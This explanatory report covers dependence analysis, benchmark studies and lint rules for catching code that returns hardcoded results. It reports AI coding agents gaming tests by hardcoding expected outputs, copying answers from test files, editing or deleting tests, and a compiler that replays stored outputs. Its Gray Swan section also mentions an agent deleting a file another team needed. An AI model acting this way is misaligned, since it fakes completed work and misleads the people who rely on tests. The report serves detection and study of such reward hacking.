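# Static and Dataflow Analysis for Functions Whose Outputs Ignore Their Inputs

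## What does it mean for a function to ignore its inputs?

A function takes inputs, called parameters, and usually computes its result from them. A function with a hardcoded result instead returns a value someone wrote in advance, whatever the caller passes in. Programmers leave such values behind as placeholders or by mistake. AI coding agents, which are language models that write, edit and run code on their own, sometimes submit them because a fixed answer is enough to pass the tests they can see. This is a form of reward hacking, which means satisfying the tests or score that measure a task without doing the task. In *EvilGenie*, a benchmark for reward hacking, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) class a solution as hardcoded if it handles some or all of the test cases without solving the problem in general. They found that commercial agents submitted such solutions, though rarely when the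 problem was well specified.

Static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it, is one way to catch functions that ignore their inputs. Compilers have used it since the early 1960s. The textbook *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2025) lists whether a variable's value depends on the program's input among the questions that matter to a compiler. If it does not, the compiler can compute the value once, ahead of time. People looking for hardcoded results need to answer the same question, but for them a value that does not depend on the input is a problem.

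### The late fee

Suppose a library needs a function `late_fee(days, daily_rate)` that returns `days * daily_rate`, and the only test for it is that `late_fee(3, 1.5)` equals 4.5. An agent submits this:

```python
def late_fee(days, daily_rate):
    return 4.5
```

The test passes, but a borrower who returns a book ten days late at the same rate owes 15 and gets a bill for 4.5.

To state what is wrong with this function without mentioning late fees, one needs a definition of dependence. Cousot (2019), in *Abstract Semantic Dependency*, gives one for pure functions, meaning functions whose result comes from their arguments alone and which change nothing else in the program. The result depends on a parameter if changing that parameter, and nothing else, can change the result. For a function $f$ of a number of days $d$ and a rate $r$:

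$$f \text{ depends on the days} \iff \exists\, d, d', r :\; f(d, r) \neq f(d', r)$$

Couceiro and Lehtonen (2007) state the same condition for any number of arguments in *Generalizations of Świerczkowski's lemma and the arity gap of finite functions* and call the pair of inputs a witness. For the intended function, (3, 1.5) and (4, 1.5) form a witness, since the fees are 4.5 and 6. The inputs (3, 0) and (4, 0) do not, because both fees are zero when the rate is zero, so a badly chosen value for one argument can hide a dependence on another.

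Independence is the negation, and so an equality that has to hold everywhere:

$$\forall\, d, d', r :\; f(d, r) = f(d', r)$$

*On abstract and concrete minions* (2025), an algebra thesis, defines an "inessential" coordinate of a function this way. The submitted `late_fee` satisfies the equality for the days and the matching one for the rate. As Couceiro and Lehtonen note, the functions that depend on none of their arguments are exactly the constant functions.

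That last statement holds only if every combination of arguments is possible. Suppose the library always set the rate to half the number of days, so that the only calls were (2, 1), (3, 1.5), (4, 2) and so on. No two of these calls differ only in the days or only in the rate. Neither parameter then has a witness, and even the correct product counts as independent of both, although its results (2, 4.5, 8) vary. Couceiro and Lehtonen give the abstract version of this example. The usual solution is to judge a function on all the arguments it could receive, not just those its present callers pass.

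The product `days * daily_rate` depends on both parameters, so a function that ignores either one cannot be the function the library wanted. We can conclude this without knowing the right fee for any case. But a function that depends on both parameters can still be wrong. For example, `return days + daily_rate` is wrong but passes the test, since 3 + 1.5 is also 4.5.

### Why one run is never enough

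Both formulas involve two calls, so no single run can establish or refute that the fee ignores the days. For example, `late_fee(3, 1.5)` could return 4.5 because the function computes the product of its inputs, their sum, or a constant. By contrast, a single run with a negative fee refutes the property "the fee is never negative".

In *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner (2025) makes the same point about information flow in general, which can be judged only by comparing several executions. Properties of this kind have been called hyperproperties since 2008. The best-known example, noninterference, comes from computer security and is older than the name. It requires that the actions of a user with high clearance never change what a user with low clearance observes. If we replace the first user's actions with the number of days and the second user's observations with the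 returned fee, noninterference becomes the equality above.

Two runs that differ only in the number of days and return different fees are a witness that the fee depends on the days. If they return the same fee, we learn very little, because independence requires equal fees for every pair of day counts at every rate, and there are endlessly many of these to try. Møller and Schwartzbach quote Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Similarly, showing the absence of a dependence takes an argument that covers all runs at once, and static analysis can supply such arguments.

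Cousot's one-sentence definition assumes that the same arguments always lead to the same result, but real functions can draw random numbers or run forever. Urban and Müller allow for both in *An Abstract Interpretation Framework for Input Data Usage*. They define an input as unused if every outcome possible with one value of that input is also possible with every other value, when the other inputs stay the same. A `late_fee` that picks at random between 4.5 and 6 therefore ignores both parameters, even though two runs with different days will often return different fees. Running forever also counts as an outcome, so a version that returns 4.5 for up to thirty days and loops forever beyond that uses the days, even though it never returns a different fee.

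### Unread, read to no effect, partly used

A function can neglect a parameter in several ways, and they are not equally easy to see. Each of these lines could stand as the body of `late_fee`, with `days` a whole number:

```python
return 4.5                                       # nothing reads days
return 4.5 + 0 * days                            # reads days, to no effect
return 4.5 if days < 30 else days * daily_rate   # days matters on some calls
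```

With `return 4.5`, the independence is visible from the names alone: neither parameter occurs in the body.

`return 4.5 + 0 * days` is just as constant, but it mentions `days`, and a reader has to know about multiplication by zero to see that `days` has no effect. Cousot gives a two-step example, `y = x; y = y - x`. Each statement alone makes `y` depend on `x`, but `y` always ends at zero.

Whether a function's output depends on an input is a property of the code, whatever the programmer intended, so a function can ignore an input by accident. Urban and Müller give a short program that should decide whether a student has passed English, mathematics and science. It starts with the verdict "passed" and should change it if the student has not passed one of the subjects. In the English check, the programmer has mistakenly assigned the new value to `english` instead of to the verdict, so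 the program tests the English result but the verdict stays the same. In the science check, the programmer has typed `math` again, and the program stores the science result in a variable that it never uses. The program still runs without errors and prints a believable verdict. Urban and Müller compare it with "Growth in a Time of Debt", the 2010 economics paper by Reinhart and Rogoff, which was later found to have several flaws, including a programming error that left some of the data out of the analysis.

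The line with the condition `days < 30` does depend on `days`, because three days and forty days at a rate of 1.5 give different fees, 4.5 and 60, and one such pair is enough to meet the definition. Yet the fee is a hard-coded constant on every call below thirty days. Similarly, when a function returns several values at once, as in `return {"fee": 4.5, "days": days}`, the result depends on `days` even though the fee is always 4.5. The plain definition gives only one yes-or-no answer per parameter, so to find the constant in either case, an analyst has to apply it to a limited range of calls or to one field of the output.

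### Trees, graphs and two kinds of flow

To check any of this, a tool first has to turn the function's text into a structure it can search. A syntax tree records how the parts of the code nest. For `return days * daily_rate`, the tree has a return node at the top, a multiplication below it, and the two names below that. For `return 4.5`, the return node has a single child, the number. Møller and Schwartzbach recommend trees for analyses that can ignore the order in which statements run.

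Where order matters they use a control flow graph. Its nodes are the statements, and an arrow leads from each statement to every statement that could run next, from one entry point to one exit. An `if` has two arrows leading out of it, for true and for false. Take this body:

```python
days = 3
return days * daily_rate
```

A search of the tree finds `days` in the returned expression. But the only path in the graph from the entry to the return passes through `days = 3`, which overwrites the caller's value before the multiplication.

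Values travel along these paths in two ways. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, separated explicit flow from implicit flow, and the terms have lasted. In an explicit flow the program passes a value on directly, by assigning it or by using it as an operand, as in `fee = days * daily_rate`. In an implicit flow the value only decides which assignment runs:

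```python
fee = 4.5
if days > 30:
    fee = 9.0
return fee
```

The fee is 4.5 for three days and 9 for forty, so it depends on `days`, even though every value that `fee` can take is a constant from the source code. Denning and Denning's more compact example sets `y` to 1 and then, if `x` is 0, sets `y` to 0. When `x` can only be 0 or 1, `y` always ends up equal to `x`, even if the second assignment does not run, so skipping an assignment can carry as much information as making one.

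A condition does not always create a dependence, though. In Cousot's example `if (H) L=X; else L=X;`, both branches assign the same value, so `L` does not depend on `H`. Cousot's definition needs no separate clauses for explicit and implicit flows because it compares only results. The distinction matters for tools because most of them trace how inputs reach outputs, and some trace only explicit flows.

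### Which errors an analysis may make

No tool can correctly determine whether an output depends on an input for every program, so every tool makes some mistakes, and its designer chooses which kind. For a tool that reports ignored parameters, a false alarm is a report about a parameter that does affect the output, and a miss is an ignored parameter that the tool doesn't report.

Møller and Schwartzbach call an analyser sound if it never gives an incorrect answer, though it may answer "maybe". They add that the word causes confusion because what counts as an incorrect answer depends on the tool's purpose. People call a verification tool sound if it misses no errors of the kind it looks for, and an automated testing tool sound if every error it reports is genuine. For hardcoded results, the useful meaning is that every parameter the analyser reports as unused is in fact unused.

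Let $D$ be the set of parameters on which the result really depends, and $A$ the set that the analysis lists as possibly mattering. The analysis reports a parameter $p$ as unused when $p$ is not in $A$. If the analysis overstates dependence, $A$ contains all of $D$ and perhaps more:

$$D \subseteq A \;\text{ and }\; p \notin A \;\Longrightarrow\; p \notin D$$

Let $D$ be the set of parameters the output depends on, and $A$ the set the analysis identifies as possible dependencies. If $A$ contains all of $D$, every "unused" report is correct, but the analysis misses the unused parameters that are in $A$. If $A$ omits a parameter in $D$, the analysis wrongly reports that parameter as "unused", and readers cannot tell from the report that this result is false.

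A very crude analysis is enough to show both. Let it list every parameter whose name occurs anywhere in the function's body, outside quotation marks:

| Body of `late_fee` | Really depends on | Names found | Reported as unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return 4.5` | neither | none | both, correctly |
| `return 4.5 + 0 * days` | neither | `days` | `daily_rate`, correctly; `days` is a miss |
| `return eval("days * daily_rate")` | both | none | both, wrongly |

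`eval` is a Python function that runs text as code, so the last body computes the right fee. The crude analysis overstates dependence in ordinary code but understates it when `eval` hides the names. A tool that follows only explicit flow also understates dependence when the flow is implicit. In the version that raises the fee to 9 after thirty days, such a tool finds no path from `days` to the result and reports `days` as unused, even though it affects the fee.

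Security analyses report the opposite case, where a result depends on a secret. If such an analysis overstates dependence, it raises false alarms but misses no real dependence. When the same analysis is used to find hardcoded results, it misses some of them, but those it reports do ignore their inputs.

Cousot's own analysis errs toward overstating dependence, as compilers and security tools need. He also points out that the extremes are trivial. "Everything depends on everything" is a correct overstatement for any program, but an analysis that gives this answer would never detect a hardcoded result. The difficulty is making $A$ smaller without losing anything that belongs in it.

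To be sound, an analysis usually considers more runs than the program really has. This is safe for most properties, because whatever holds for all the runs considered also holds for the real ones, but it can make a used input look unused. Suppose an analysis of the thirty-day version records only that the fee is 4.5 or 9, whatever the number of days. That covers every real run, along with some impossible ones, such as three days and a fee of 9. In this larger set, every fee is possible for every number of days, which is Urban and Müller's condition for an unused input, even though `days` does affect the fee. Urban and Müller avoid this error by first grouping the runs by outcome and then approximating the groups, so every input their analyses report as unused really is unused.

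Working tools seldom offer such a strong guarantee. *In Defense of Soundiness*, an opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM*, reports that every realistic whole-program analysis tool known to its authors makes some deliberately unsound choices. The typical tool over-approximates what ordinary code can do but leaves out a few features that are hard to model. A JavaScript tool, for example, may treat `eval` as though it did nothing. The piece argues that developers should state such omissions openly. A reviewer can then check whether the function in question, or anything it calls, uses one of the omitted features. If not, and if the tool does over-approximate everything else, its report that an input is unused is as good as a proof.

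## How often do AI coding agents submit hardcoded results, and in what forms?

The rate depends mostly on whether a genuine solution can pass the tests. When it can, agents have hardcoded results in 0% to about 2% of their submissions. When a test is wrong or rejects correct answers, the rate has ranged from 0% to more than 40%, depending on the model and its instructions. Most published rates also include other kinds of cheating, such as editing the tests, and hardcoding can be separated out in only a few of them.

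### Cheating of all kinds, December 2026

The newest figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. For 20 models, it measured the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), lists more of the results: 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

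According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Gray Swan uses a broad definition of cheating. It covers interfering with the scoring, meeting a goal by a method that defeats its purpose, and going beyond the limits set for the agent. In one scenario, the task was to make room in a build cache that more than one team used, and the agent removed a 9,100 MB file that another team still needed. That counted as cheating but did not involve hardcoding. The percentages therefore measure how prone each model is to shortcuts in general, not how often it returns a hardcoded value.

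### When a test is wrong

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, came closer to measuring hardcoding in November 2026. The agents worked on programming problems in which one visible test had a wrong expected value, so every correct solution failed it. Suppose the library's tests for `late_fee` included one that required a fee of 4 for two days at 1.5, when the right answer is 3. An agent can pass this test with a special case:

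```python
def late_fee(days, daily_rate):
    if days == 2 and daily_rate == 1.5:
        return 4.0
    return days * daily_rate
```

The function is correct for every input except the one in the faulty test. Vaid instructed agents not to add special cases like this or change the tests, and to write "ABORT" and explain the problem if they could not complete the task.

Of 60 agents working alone on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 4 cheated (7%). In teams, 133 of 408 agents cheated in the first round (33%), before any teammate's work was available. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Cheating rose to 30 of 68 among lone agents given that sentence, and fell to 4 of 68 in teams when Vaid removed it. Agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated 94% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it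 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat.

Most, but not all, of the cheats in these totals are hardcoding. Vaid counted a submission as a cheat if it passed the faulty test by naming specific test inputs, adjusting a value against the rules, or modifying the test file. A general formula that happened to fit the visible tests counted as honest, so `return days + daily_rate`, which passes the library's original test by coincidence, would not be a cheat.

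### Copying from the test file or from the prompt

In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (August 2026), Gomez counted hardcoding and test edits separately, using the environment that Gabor and colleagues had built for EvilGenie.

In EvilGenie, an agent works in a directory with four files: the problem statement, a solution template, a script that runs the tests, and `test_cases.json`, which holds the visible tests with their expected outputs. The agent can open, edit and run all four, so it can copy the expected outputs into its solution, write a solution that looks them up in the file each time it runs, or change the tests. Gabor and colleagues took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. They held out a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, which the agent never sees. They call nine of the problems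 ambiguous because the checker accepts only one of several valid answers or some of the test data break the problem's rules.

Gomez ran eight models five times on each of the nine ambiguous problems under the ordinary instructions, for a total of 360 runs. The agents hardcoded answers in 50 runs (14%) and edited test files in 35 (10%). Both behaviours are called "reward hacking", but in 30 of the 35 runs with edits, the submitted solution was correct and the original checker was at fault.

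Four of the models never edited a test file in any of the study's main conditions, so every run Gomez counted against them under the ordinary instructions involved hardcoding. There were 10 such runs out of 45 for GPT-5.3-Codex, 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 5 for Claude Fable 5 and 4 for Kimi K2.7 Code.

These rates are high partly because of how Gomez chose the models. Gomez left out of the main experiment six other models that cheated in fewer than 8% of their screening runs. Together, those six hardcoded results or edited tests in 10 of 270 runs. Cheating rates varied even more between problems than between models. Agents cheated in 77.5% of runs on a problem where the expected output is an arbitrary pick among valid answers. The rate was 2.5% on another problem, where the only defect was in the held-out tests and the agents therefore had no visible conflict to get around.

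Gomez also distinguishes two sources of copied answers. An agent can open `test_cases.json`, find the expected outputs and write code that returns them for the matching inputs, or it can take the answer from a worked example in the problem statement without opening any file. Copying from the file accounted for "the large majority" of the cases that an AI judge confirmed by reading the submitted code. The taxonomy gives no rate for copying from the prompt. The distinction matters to developers, who can hide the test file but can hardly remove every example from the task description.

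Instructions substantially reduced both hardcoding and test edits. When Gomez added a written policy prohibiting both, hardcoding fell from 50 runs to 12. It fell to 4 when agents also had a tool for reporting faulty tests to a human. Test edits fell more slowly, from 35 to 23 with the policy alone and to 15 with the policy and the tool. A model's hardcoding rate therefore means little without the instructions it was given.

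### Large programs and a compiler that compiles nothing

Contest solutions are short. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, looked at bigger programs in May 2026, with 30 tasks that range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check each feature separately, while the held-out tests combine features in ways that the specification already requires. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows one at a time, and a held-out test would do both in a single query. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

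$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}$$

Nearly every agent scored close to perfect on the visible tests, so almost all the variation in $\Delta$ came from the held-out tests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points. The gap grew with program size. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks with more than 25,000. The fitted trend with size explains only about a fifth of the variation ($R^2 = 0.21$).

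One of the largest gaps between visible and held-out test results came from a C compiler written by OpenAI's agent Codex. The compiler passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Codex had compiled the visible test programs with GCC, run them, and stored what they printed in a 2,900-line table. Its compiler hashes the source text, looks up the hash in the table, and emits code that prints the stored output.

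The same run had earlier produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure around the agent kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests, so it discarded that compiler. The hardcoded result is therefore partly due to the selection rule.

$\Delta$ does not measure the rate of hardcoding, because deliberate exploits like the compiler were rare among the representative programs that Zhao and colleagues inspected. The usual cause of a large $\Delta$ was that an agent had built each feature separately and the features did not work together. One database computed its answers from the query and passed every visible test, but it passed only 35% of the held-out ones because its grouping code could not find columns that came from a join.

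### The 2025 baseline

In 2025, Gabor and colleagues tested three commercial agents in the EvilGenie environment. The agents used models that are now several generations old, but the results remain useful because they separate hardcoding from everything else and most of the problems have sound tests. The table gives submission counts calculated from the published percentages.

| | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
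|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded, 145 unambiguous problems | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Hardcoded, 9 ambiguous problems | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Modified test files, 145 unambiguous | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Deleted test files, 145 unambiguous | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Heuristic solution, 145 unambiguous | 1 | 30 | 0 |

The three agents together hardcoded 4 of 435 submissions on the unambiguous problems and 9 of 27 on the ambiguous ones. The second figure comes from very few runs, but Gomez's larger sample shows the same pattern. In its three cases on unambiguous problems, Claude Code hardcoded only a small subset of the tests, and some of these submissions failed even the visible tests.

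The heuristic solutions in the bottom row matter for static analysis because some of them return hardcoded values. Gabor and colleagues use the term for programs that follow a structured approach that works for many of the tests but does not solve the problem in general. Some of these programs work out small inputs by brute force and return a fixed value for large ones, for instance 0 where 0 is usually right, much like the version of `late_fee` that charges 4.5 for anything under thirty days. Gabor and colleagues treat such programs as misbehaviour short of reward hacking. Counting all 30 heuristic solutions as hardcoded would raise Claude Code's rate from 2% to 23%. That would be too high, since other heuristics only restrict a search, and the published table does not separate the two kinds.

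Gabor and colleagues also ran a wider set of models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in the same setup. They found no significant trend in reward hacking over time, though the rate fell among Anthropic's reasoning models. They could not rule out that the behaviour had merely moved to harder problems.

### What the code does with its input

By far the best-documented form is the lookup, in which the function uses its input to select a stored answer. Gomez's agents did this with values from the test file, and the C compiler did it on a larger scale. For the late fee it might look like this:

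```python
def late_fee(days, daily_rate):
    known = {(3, 1.5): 4.5, (4, 1.5): 6.0}
    return known.get((days, daily_rate), 0)
```

Both parameters affect the result. At a rate of 1.5, changing three days to four changes the fee, and so does changing the rate from 1.5 to 2 for three days. An analyser that reports unused parameters will correctly report none, although the function calculates nothing. If the solution reads `test_cases.json` when it runs, the stored answers do not appear in its source code.

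A function that ignores all its inputs is the simplest case to define, but the benchmarks are unlikely to catch one, because a single constant will seldom satisfy many tests with different expected outputs. SpecBench, for example, has an average of 59 visible tests per task. Returning a constant works when there is only one test, as with the original `late_fee`, or when the check is weak. Gabor and colleagues recall an old example from GenProg, a program that evolved code automatically. Told to sort a list, it returned an empty one, because the checker only verified that the output was in order. None of these studies gives a rate for functions that ignore all their inputs.

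They also don't give one for code that reads its input but doesn't let it affect the output, such as `return 4.5 + 0 * days`. A judge who recognised the trick would presumably count it as hardcoding, so the totals may include a few cases. The closest category in Gomez's taxonomy is a guessed condition that resembles the correct argument with no real attempt behind it, and there were only a handful of those. The match is inexact because a guessed condition can still change the answer.

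The remaining form uses the input for every output field except one, as in `{"fee": 4.5, "days": days}`. Whether a study finds this form depends largely on its tasks. Most of Vaid's experiments used problems whose answer is a single integer, so the form could not occur in them. Business software often returns records with many fields, so the lack of a count doesn't show that the form is rare.

Stored values in the code are not always a sign of cheating. In one EvilGenie submission, Claude calculated the answer properly, then compared it with known results such as 33.4 to match the number of decimals in the test file. Gabor and colleagues did not count this as reward hacking because the constants affected only the format.

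There are reports of hardcoded results outside benchmarks, but no figures for how often they occur. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users described in public posts, sorted by an AI classifier. It labels 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering, but has no category for hardcoded results. People can only report what they notice, and a plausible constant is easy to overlook. The collection also doesn't record how many agent sessions went well, so even a complete count of its hardcoded results would not give a frequency.

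## Which hardcoded functions do ordinary lint rules report?

A linter is a program that checks source code for suspicious patterns, usually one function at a time and fast enough to run while a programmer types. Each pattern is defined by a lint rule. Programmers use linters mainly to keep code readable and catch small mistakes, but three kinds of rule can also catch a hardcoded result: those that report functions that always return the same constant, unused parameters, and unexplained numbers.

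These rules work on the crudest hardcoded functions and fail on slightly less crude ones. Here are three versions of `late_fee`, each of which charges 4.5 whatever the arguments:

```python
def late_fee(days, daily_rate):      # bare return
    return 4.5

def late_fee(days, daily_rate):      # two branches
    if days > 30:
        return 4.5
    return 4.5

def late_fee(days, daily_rate):      # logging
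    fee = 4.5
    log(days, daily_rate)
    return fee
```

Several common lint rules report the bare return, and several others report the two branches. Most of these rules don't report the logging version, though it is only two lines longer than the bare return and no harder to write.

### Constant returns

SonarSource, which makes the code checker SonarQube, has a rule called S3400, "Methods should not return constants". According to its *Java static code analysis*, the rule reports a method whose only statement returns a constant. SonarSource objects that calling such a method wastes time and will probably mislead programmers into "thinking that something more is done". That objection fits the bare-return `late_fee` well. The recommended fix, replacing the method with a named constant, suits it less well because every borrower would still owe 4.5.

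S3400 is on by default. MarkLee131, in *False negative java:S3400*, ran it in SonarQube Community Build 26.7 with the standard set of rules. The rule reported a method that returns the text `"fixed"`, but not one that returns `Collections.singletonList("fixed").get(0)`, which puts the same text into a one-item list and takes it out. SonarSource's support staff confirmed that the rule recognises only a literal written directly in the return statement. The rule therefore misses the logging version, both because that version has three statements and because it returns a variable.

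S3516, "Methods returns should not be invariant", also in SonarSource's *Java static code analysis*, covers methods with branches. It reports a method with several return statements that all return the same value. SonarSource argues that a method designed to return a fixed value may just be poor design, but that one which does so on every path through its logic "is surely a bug". In the rule's example, a method stores 12 in a local variable and returns that variable from both branches, so S3516 also reports constants returned through a variable. It doesn't report the logging version, which has only one return statement, and S3400 doesn't either, because that version has too many statements.

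Other companies have set the same limit. PVS-Studio's *V657. Function always returns the same value of NN* describes a rule for C and C++ that reports a function only if it has several return points with the same numerical value, keeps no state and changes no global variables. PVS-Studio's *V3009. It's odd that this method always returns one and the same* (2015), for C#, and *V6014. It's odd that this method always returns one and the same* (2018), for Java, extend the rule to text, enumeration values, named constants and read-only fields. All three descriptions use the same example, a function that tests whether its argument is 33 and returns 1 either way. PVS-Studio comments that the programmer most likely meant to return different values.

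DCM's Dart rule *function-always-returns-same-value* reports functions that return the same constant from all their branches. Printing or logging doesn't exempt a function, since one of the rule's examples of a violation prints a greeting in one branch. However, all the examples have more than one return.

Looking for repeated returns is a sensible way to find honest mistakes. Someone who writes an `if` and returns the same number from both branches has probably copied a line and forgotten to change it. But an agent that wants one test to pass has no reason to write the `if`.

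### What "the same value" means

S3516 can report a method that doesn't return a constant. The rule relies on symbolic execution, in which an analyser works through a method using symbols in place of unknown values. Answering Karr (2017), in *Why exactly does it report that a condition is always true?*, the SonarSource developer Michael Gumowski explained that the engine follows a method's control flow graph to explore the states the method can reach. S3516 applies if every path returns the same symbol, even when the symbol's value varies from call to call.

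In *FP S3516 Methods should not be invariant*, the user dandoy reported a warning from this rule as a false alarm. The method dandoy posted gets a name from its parent class, prints one of several messages depending on the name's length, and returns the name after each message. The parent class supplies "A" if the input is "one" and "B" otherwise, so the result depends on the input, yet the warning was "Refactor this method to not always return the same value". Another user defended the rule, saying that one return statement would be enough because they all return whatever the parent class supplied, and SonarSource's staff agreed.

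The two sides were using different definitions. Let $r_1, \dots, r_k$ be the expressions that the $k$ return statements return, and $x$ the method's input. The defenders of the warning had this equality in mind:

$$r_1(x) = r_2(x) = \dots = r_k(x) \quad \text{for each } x$$

S3516 thus compares return statements for the same input, while independence compares results for different inputs. A correct late fee can satisfy the rule's condition:

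```python
fee = days * daily_rate
if days > 30:
    log("very late")
    return fee
return fee
```

Both statements return `fee`, so the function returns "the same value" in the sense SonarSource's staff defended, even though the fee is correct. A reviewer looking for hardcoded results has to check where the returned value came from before drawing any conclusion from an S3516 warning.

mfroehlich, in *[java:s3516] FP, if input value is returned*, proposed removing some of these reports by having the rule ignore methods that return one of their own parameters, as methods that validate an argument often do. SonarSource agreed that mfroehlich's case was a false alarm, but traced it to a fault in how the engine handles certain exceptions. The warning disappeared when the same method used a different type of exception.

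### Unused parameters

Unused-parameter rules report any parameter that a function's body never reads, whatever the function returns. This is close to the crude name search from the earlier late-fee table, applied to one function at a time.

For the bare return, such a rule reports both `days` and `daily_rate`. Microsoft's *Remove unused parameter* documents rule IDE0060 for C# and Visual Basic, and its examples are hardcoded functions that each take one parameter, ignore it and return 1. Astral's *unused-function-argument (ARG001)* describes the equivalent rule in Ruff, a Python linter. In Rust, the compiler gives the warning itself, so programmers don't need the linter Clippy for this. A compiler message posted by the user jake77 shows that the check covers parameters and is on by default.

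Defaults vary among other linters' rules. Microsoft's IDE0060 applies to public and non-public methods unless a project restricts it. Its predecessor, *CA1801*, is off by default in .NET 8. Astral puts Ruff's rule for class methods, *unused-class-method-argument (ARG003)*, in the category "pedantic", which suggests that Astral expects many projects not to use it.

In the two-branch version, the condition reads `days`, so the rules report only `daily_rate`. The warning is still useful, but a reviewer could easily assume that the function works and just has a leftover parameter. In Microsoft's example for CA1801, a leftover parameter is the only fault. The method takes two numbers and returns the first as text, so its result depends on its input.

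The rules don't report the logging version, because `log(days, daily_rate)` reads both parameters and the rules don't consider what happens to a value after the function has read it. Pylint's *unused-argument / W0613*, the documentation for another Python linter, shows this with a function that should print the coordinates of a point. The faulty version prints `x` twice and never reads `y`, much like Urban and Müller's program, which uses `math` where it should use `science`. The corrected version prints both coordinates and returns nothing, and the rule is right not to report it, since the function's job is to print. But because printing counts as use, a single log line in `late_fee` is enough to count every parameter as used.

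Even where the rules do report a parameter, their standard remedies leave the hardcoded result in place. Microsoft notes that a CA1801 violation sometimes points to a bug, because the method should have used the parameter. But the usual advice is to remove the parameter or, if it has to stay, to start its name with an underscore:

```python
def late_fee(_days, _daily_rate):
    return 4.5
```

Ruff and the Rust compiler don't report an unused parameter if its name starts with an underscore. IDE0060 exempts only a bare underscore or an underscore followed by a number, such as `_1`. Programmers use this convention to mark a parameter as intentionally unused, but the tools can't determine whether there was a good reason for leaving it unused.

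### Unexplained numbers

Many linters have a rule against "magic numbers", which are numbers that appear in code without explanation. Such a rule reports `return 4.5` because the 4.5 is unexplained, but it doesn't check whether the result depends on the arguments. It would also report the 30 in `days > 30`, even in a correct function.

Programmers usually satisfy a magic-number rule by giving the number a name. ESLint's *no-magic-numbers*, for JavaScript, accepts any number that a declaration assigns to a variable, so it allows `let fee = 4.5` and the logging version passes. A stricter setting, off by default, requires the variable to be a constant, but `const fee = 4.5` satisfies that too. The rule is also not in ESLint's recommended set, and its source code marks it "recommended: false".

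Checkstyle's *MagicNumber*, for Java, is stricter about variables. It reports `int j = 8` inside a method as well as `return 10`. It also reports the logging version, unless the programmer writes `final double fee = 4.5`. Checkstyle treats any variable declared `final` as a properly defined constant.

ESLint's rule against unnamed numbers exempts no specific values unless the user lists them. Other tools exempt a list of values by default, often including hardcoded results. Checkstyle allows −1, 0, 1 and 2. The C++ checker clang-tidy, from the LLVM project, allows whole numbers from 0 to 4 and the decimals 0.0, 1.0 and 100.0. A Java inspection by JetBrains allows every whole number from 0 to 10, plus 100 and 1000. These lists exist because programmers often use small numbers for good reasons, such as counting from zero. But all three lists include the 0 that some EvilGenie programs returned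 for large inputs. The rules don't cover results that are not numbers, such as `True`, "passed" or an empty list.

Lint rules can also miss answers stored in larger structures. By default, ESLint does not report numbers used as object properties, so a record such as `{fee: 4.5, days: days}`, in which only the fee is fixed, gets no warning. Checkstyle accepts numbers in a `final` array or in a method call whose result is assigned to a `final` variable, so an agent could keep a whole table of expected outputs in such a variable. None of these rules compares the numbers in the code with those in the tests.

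### Tools that follow the value

To catch the logging version, a tool has to determine that `fee` still holds 4.5 when the function returns it. A few everyday tools track values this way, though some are more likely than others to report this function.

The clearest case is CLion, JetBrains' C and C++ editor. JetBrains' *List of C/C++ inspections* includes "Constant function result", which detects functions that always return the same constant. It is a data-flow check and appears as a warning by default. JetBrains' *Functions whose return value is always the same constant* documents the check and mentions no requirement that a function have several return statements or return a literal.

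JetBrains' *Striving For Better C++ Code, Part I* (2023) explains the method. CLion builds a control flow graph for each function and records, at every statement, which values each variable may hold. The published examples use whole numbers, so suppose that the library counts in cents:

```cpp
int late_fee(int days, int daily_rate) {
    int fee = 450;            // fee can only be 450
    log(days, daily_rate);    // this call cannot change fee
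    return fee;               // fee is still 450
}
```

Only 450 reaches the return statement, so the inspection should report the function. Logging makes no difference, because the analysis tracks `fee` regardless of what else the function reads.

CLion goes further than this, in a way that can mislead a reviewer. In JetBrains' example, a function called `foo` sets `y` to 2 if its parameter `x` is 1, and to 3 otherwise, then returns `y`. The program calls `foo` only once, with 1, so CLion concludes that `x` is always 1, that the program never reaches the assignment of 3, and that `foo` always returns 2. This is true of the current program, but `foo` still depends on `x` under the definition that considers every argument a function could receive, since any other number would give 3. A function that an agent has just written may well have only one caller, so it could get the same warning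 even if it is correct. The reviewer then has to check whether the constant comes from the function or from its caller.

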